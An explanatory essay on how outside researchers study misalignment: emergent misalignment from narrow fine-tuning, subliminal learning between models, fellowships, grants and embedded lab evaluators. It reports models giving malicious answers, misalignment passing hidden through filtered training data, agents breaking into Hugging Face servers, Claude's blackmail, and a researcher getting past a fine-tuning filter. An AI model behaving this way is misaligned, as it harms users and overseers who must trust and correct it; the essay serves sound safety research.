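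Researchers outside the labs got surprisingly far without any of this. A team at Imperial College London produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, bad financial advice, or tips on extreme sports. The original experiments had suggested that larger models were more vulnerable, but the Imperial team found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to train on a single rented chip, gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost always coherent. A related study of open models found that separately trained misaligned models had changed in nearly the same internal direction, much as OpenAI's work would suggest.

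OpenAI's access was therefore most valuable for confirming the mechanism in a widely used commercial model and developing the warning test. Wang and colleagues, who were studying misbehaviour that a nonprofit had already found, acknowledge that their case was easy because they knew what to look for.

### Doubts in 2026

In a later paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon repeatedly misaligned models and tried to repair them. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. Most of the apparent quick repair disappeared once they accounted for differences in answer length. They did not test OpenAI's models, so they have not shown that its repair result is wrong, but their findings are a reason to check more carefully any repair that relies on brief training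 on good examples.

*Position* (2026), which argues that claims about misaligned models need stronger evidence, reports that training data need not be malicious to produce misaligned answers. The researchers trained models on unusual preferences about either aesthetics or excrement, then asked each model eight questions, 150 times each. Of the coherent answers, 54 out of 918 (5.9%) were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences, and 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the preferences about excrement. Other researchers had found a rate of about 4% after training a model on malicious code.

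In the original study, training on ordinary secure code caused no misalignment, so further training alone is not enough to cause it. Any odd training may still be able to misalign a model, with malice playing little part. But a model that learns to prefer disgusting things may also be imitating a crude or provocative character, which would fit the persona explanation reasonably well.

Two other studies support the idea that the tendency exists before the bad training begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located a set of persona-related patterns in a model before it was misaligned. Because the patterns came first, the paper treats them as a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning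 to partly predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still describes the cause of the broad effect as contested. Part of the difficulty is that most studies changed only the training and kept the original paper's test, which has measurement problems. Its scores can shift a lot if a different model judges the same answers, and it doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 2026 paper's benchmark tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each model given harmful training with one given similar but harmless training.

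The discovery brought many contributors to the field, but their work is less broad than the number of papers suggests, because varying an existing cheap experiment is easier than inventing a new one. This is only a problem if the shared experiment is flawed, since the flaw would affect everyone who uses it.

### Subliminal learning as shared work

The second case, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), had a lab's support from the start. People from the Anthropic Fellows programme wrote it with Anthropic staff and outside researchers, including Betley and Evans.

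They told a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too, though none of the sequences mentioned them, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains. According to Anthropic's advertisement for the programme, as copied on Gravityer, misalignment can pass between models in the same way, even after researchers carefully filter the data, but only if teacher and student start from the same base model. This matters to labs because they often train new models on text that older ones have written.

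The project's main demonstrations used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and an open-weight Qwen model, so they didn't require private access to Claude. Anthropic contributed mostly people and money. A well-funded group with no connection to Anthropic could probably have done the same experiments if it had thought of them.

The choice of models later made the results hard to check. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anyone can pay OpenAI to run the experiment, but the company does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models. The critics therefore had to use open-weight models and could not examine the training behind some of the strongest original results.

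### Fellowships and public grants

Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and gives each project about $15,000 a month for computing power. The programme lasts four months, as a University of Chicago listing confirms, so one fellowship costs about

$65,000 + 4 × $15,000 = $125,000,

not counting the time of mentors, who include Jan Leike. Fellows mainly use open models and public services, and the company expects them to produce something public. In earlier groups, more than 80% wrote papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the programme now takes several groups a year and has expanded beyond safety into security, reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems and economics and policy.

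This is good value if it produces researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. Fellows do not need previous experience, and they get the close supervision that is hardest to find elsewhere. But their projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, and more than 40% of the first group went on to work there full-time. The programme brings in newcomers, but it also helps Anthropic, the largest employer, choose the best of them.

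MATS is more independent. It is a nonprofit, and its mentors come from universities and nonprofits as well as labs. Its fellows usually publish their work and have contributed to more papers than fellows of any similar programme. A mentor from a lab can tell a fellow which ideas have already failed there, where confidentiality allows, but cannot hand over an unreleased model.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds researchers rather than mentoring them. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and computing power for some projects. A professor can use a grant of that size to keep a research group at a university, which a fellowship cannot do. Anthropic is one of the funders, but a government institute runs the competition, so the company is somewhat removed from the choice of projects. The grants do not give researchers access to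 private models, so they help most with theory and with experiments on publicly available models.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Evaluators used to test finished models shortly before release, which would have been too late to catch the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers much earlier in development.

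Evaluators had been gaining access for some time. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Control over publication changed more slowly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic likewise had the right to veto that review, though it made no redactions.

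Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms in October. METR's team now has "employee-like" access, and Anthropic can require limited redactions but cannot veto a report. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace and equipment at the company.

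OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms, based on the evaluators' own announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal systems, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
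| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A few models and selected alignment tests, including the models' full reasoning | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | The company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Subject to redaction and requests for delay |
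| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

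The rules on conversations are particularly restrictive, because Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. An employee can point evaluators to a blind spot, but the public may never hear about it if the evidence is also confidential. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses that Apollo can at least explain publicly how such limits affected its work. Transluce has a similar right and will report which requests for further access OpenAI turned down. It will also give an uncensored version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

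Money is a smaller problem than permission. Transluce, like METR, takes no payment from the company it evaluates. Goodfire is a company, and its position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, though he cites a report that Goodfire refused an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion because it thought it could do more good by refusing.

Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. Financial independence is possible with enough donors, but operational independence is much harder because an evaluator that studies unreleased models needs access from the developer. If a critical report makes the developer less likely to grant access again, even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be careful. There would be less pressure if several labs offered access or if a law required them to.

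### Where newcomers can get in

The embedded posts go to staff the labs already know and trust, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. A graduate student with an unusual idea is better off with an open-weight model and a fellowship or grant.

Emergent misalignment suggests how much such a person could achieve. The main result needed only a modest dataset, a public service and someone curious enough to ask a coding model about its values. Evans had already worked on AI safety at Oxford, but the follow-up experiments were cheap enough for newcomers. Outsiders who entered a star's subfield in the life sciences brought ideas from elsewhere, while in this case an outside group started a new line of research that researchers at a lab then joined.

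Even ingenious researchers need access to a particular frontier model to learn how it acquired a bad behavior, such as Claude's blackmail. They can study the same process in an open model, but they may not learn whether the commercial one behaves the same way.

Even the cheap method depended on OpenAI. Its filter reasonably rejected the first training file, because the examples did teach a model to write dangerous code. Betley persisted, but another researcher might have given up, and nobody would have known what they had missed. A lab could reduce this risk by letting vetted safety researchers submit training files that its ordinary rules forbid, and by publishing how many requests it refuses.
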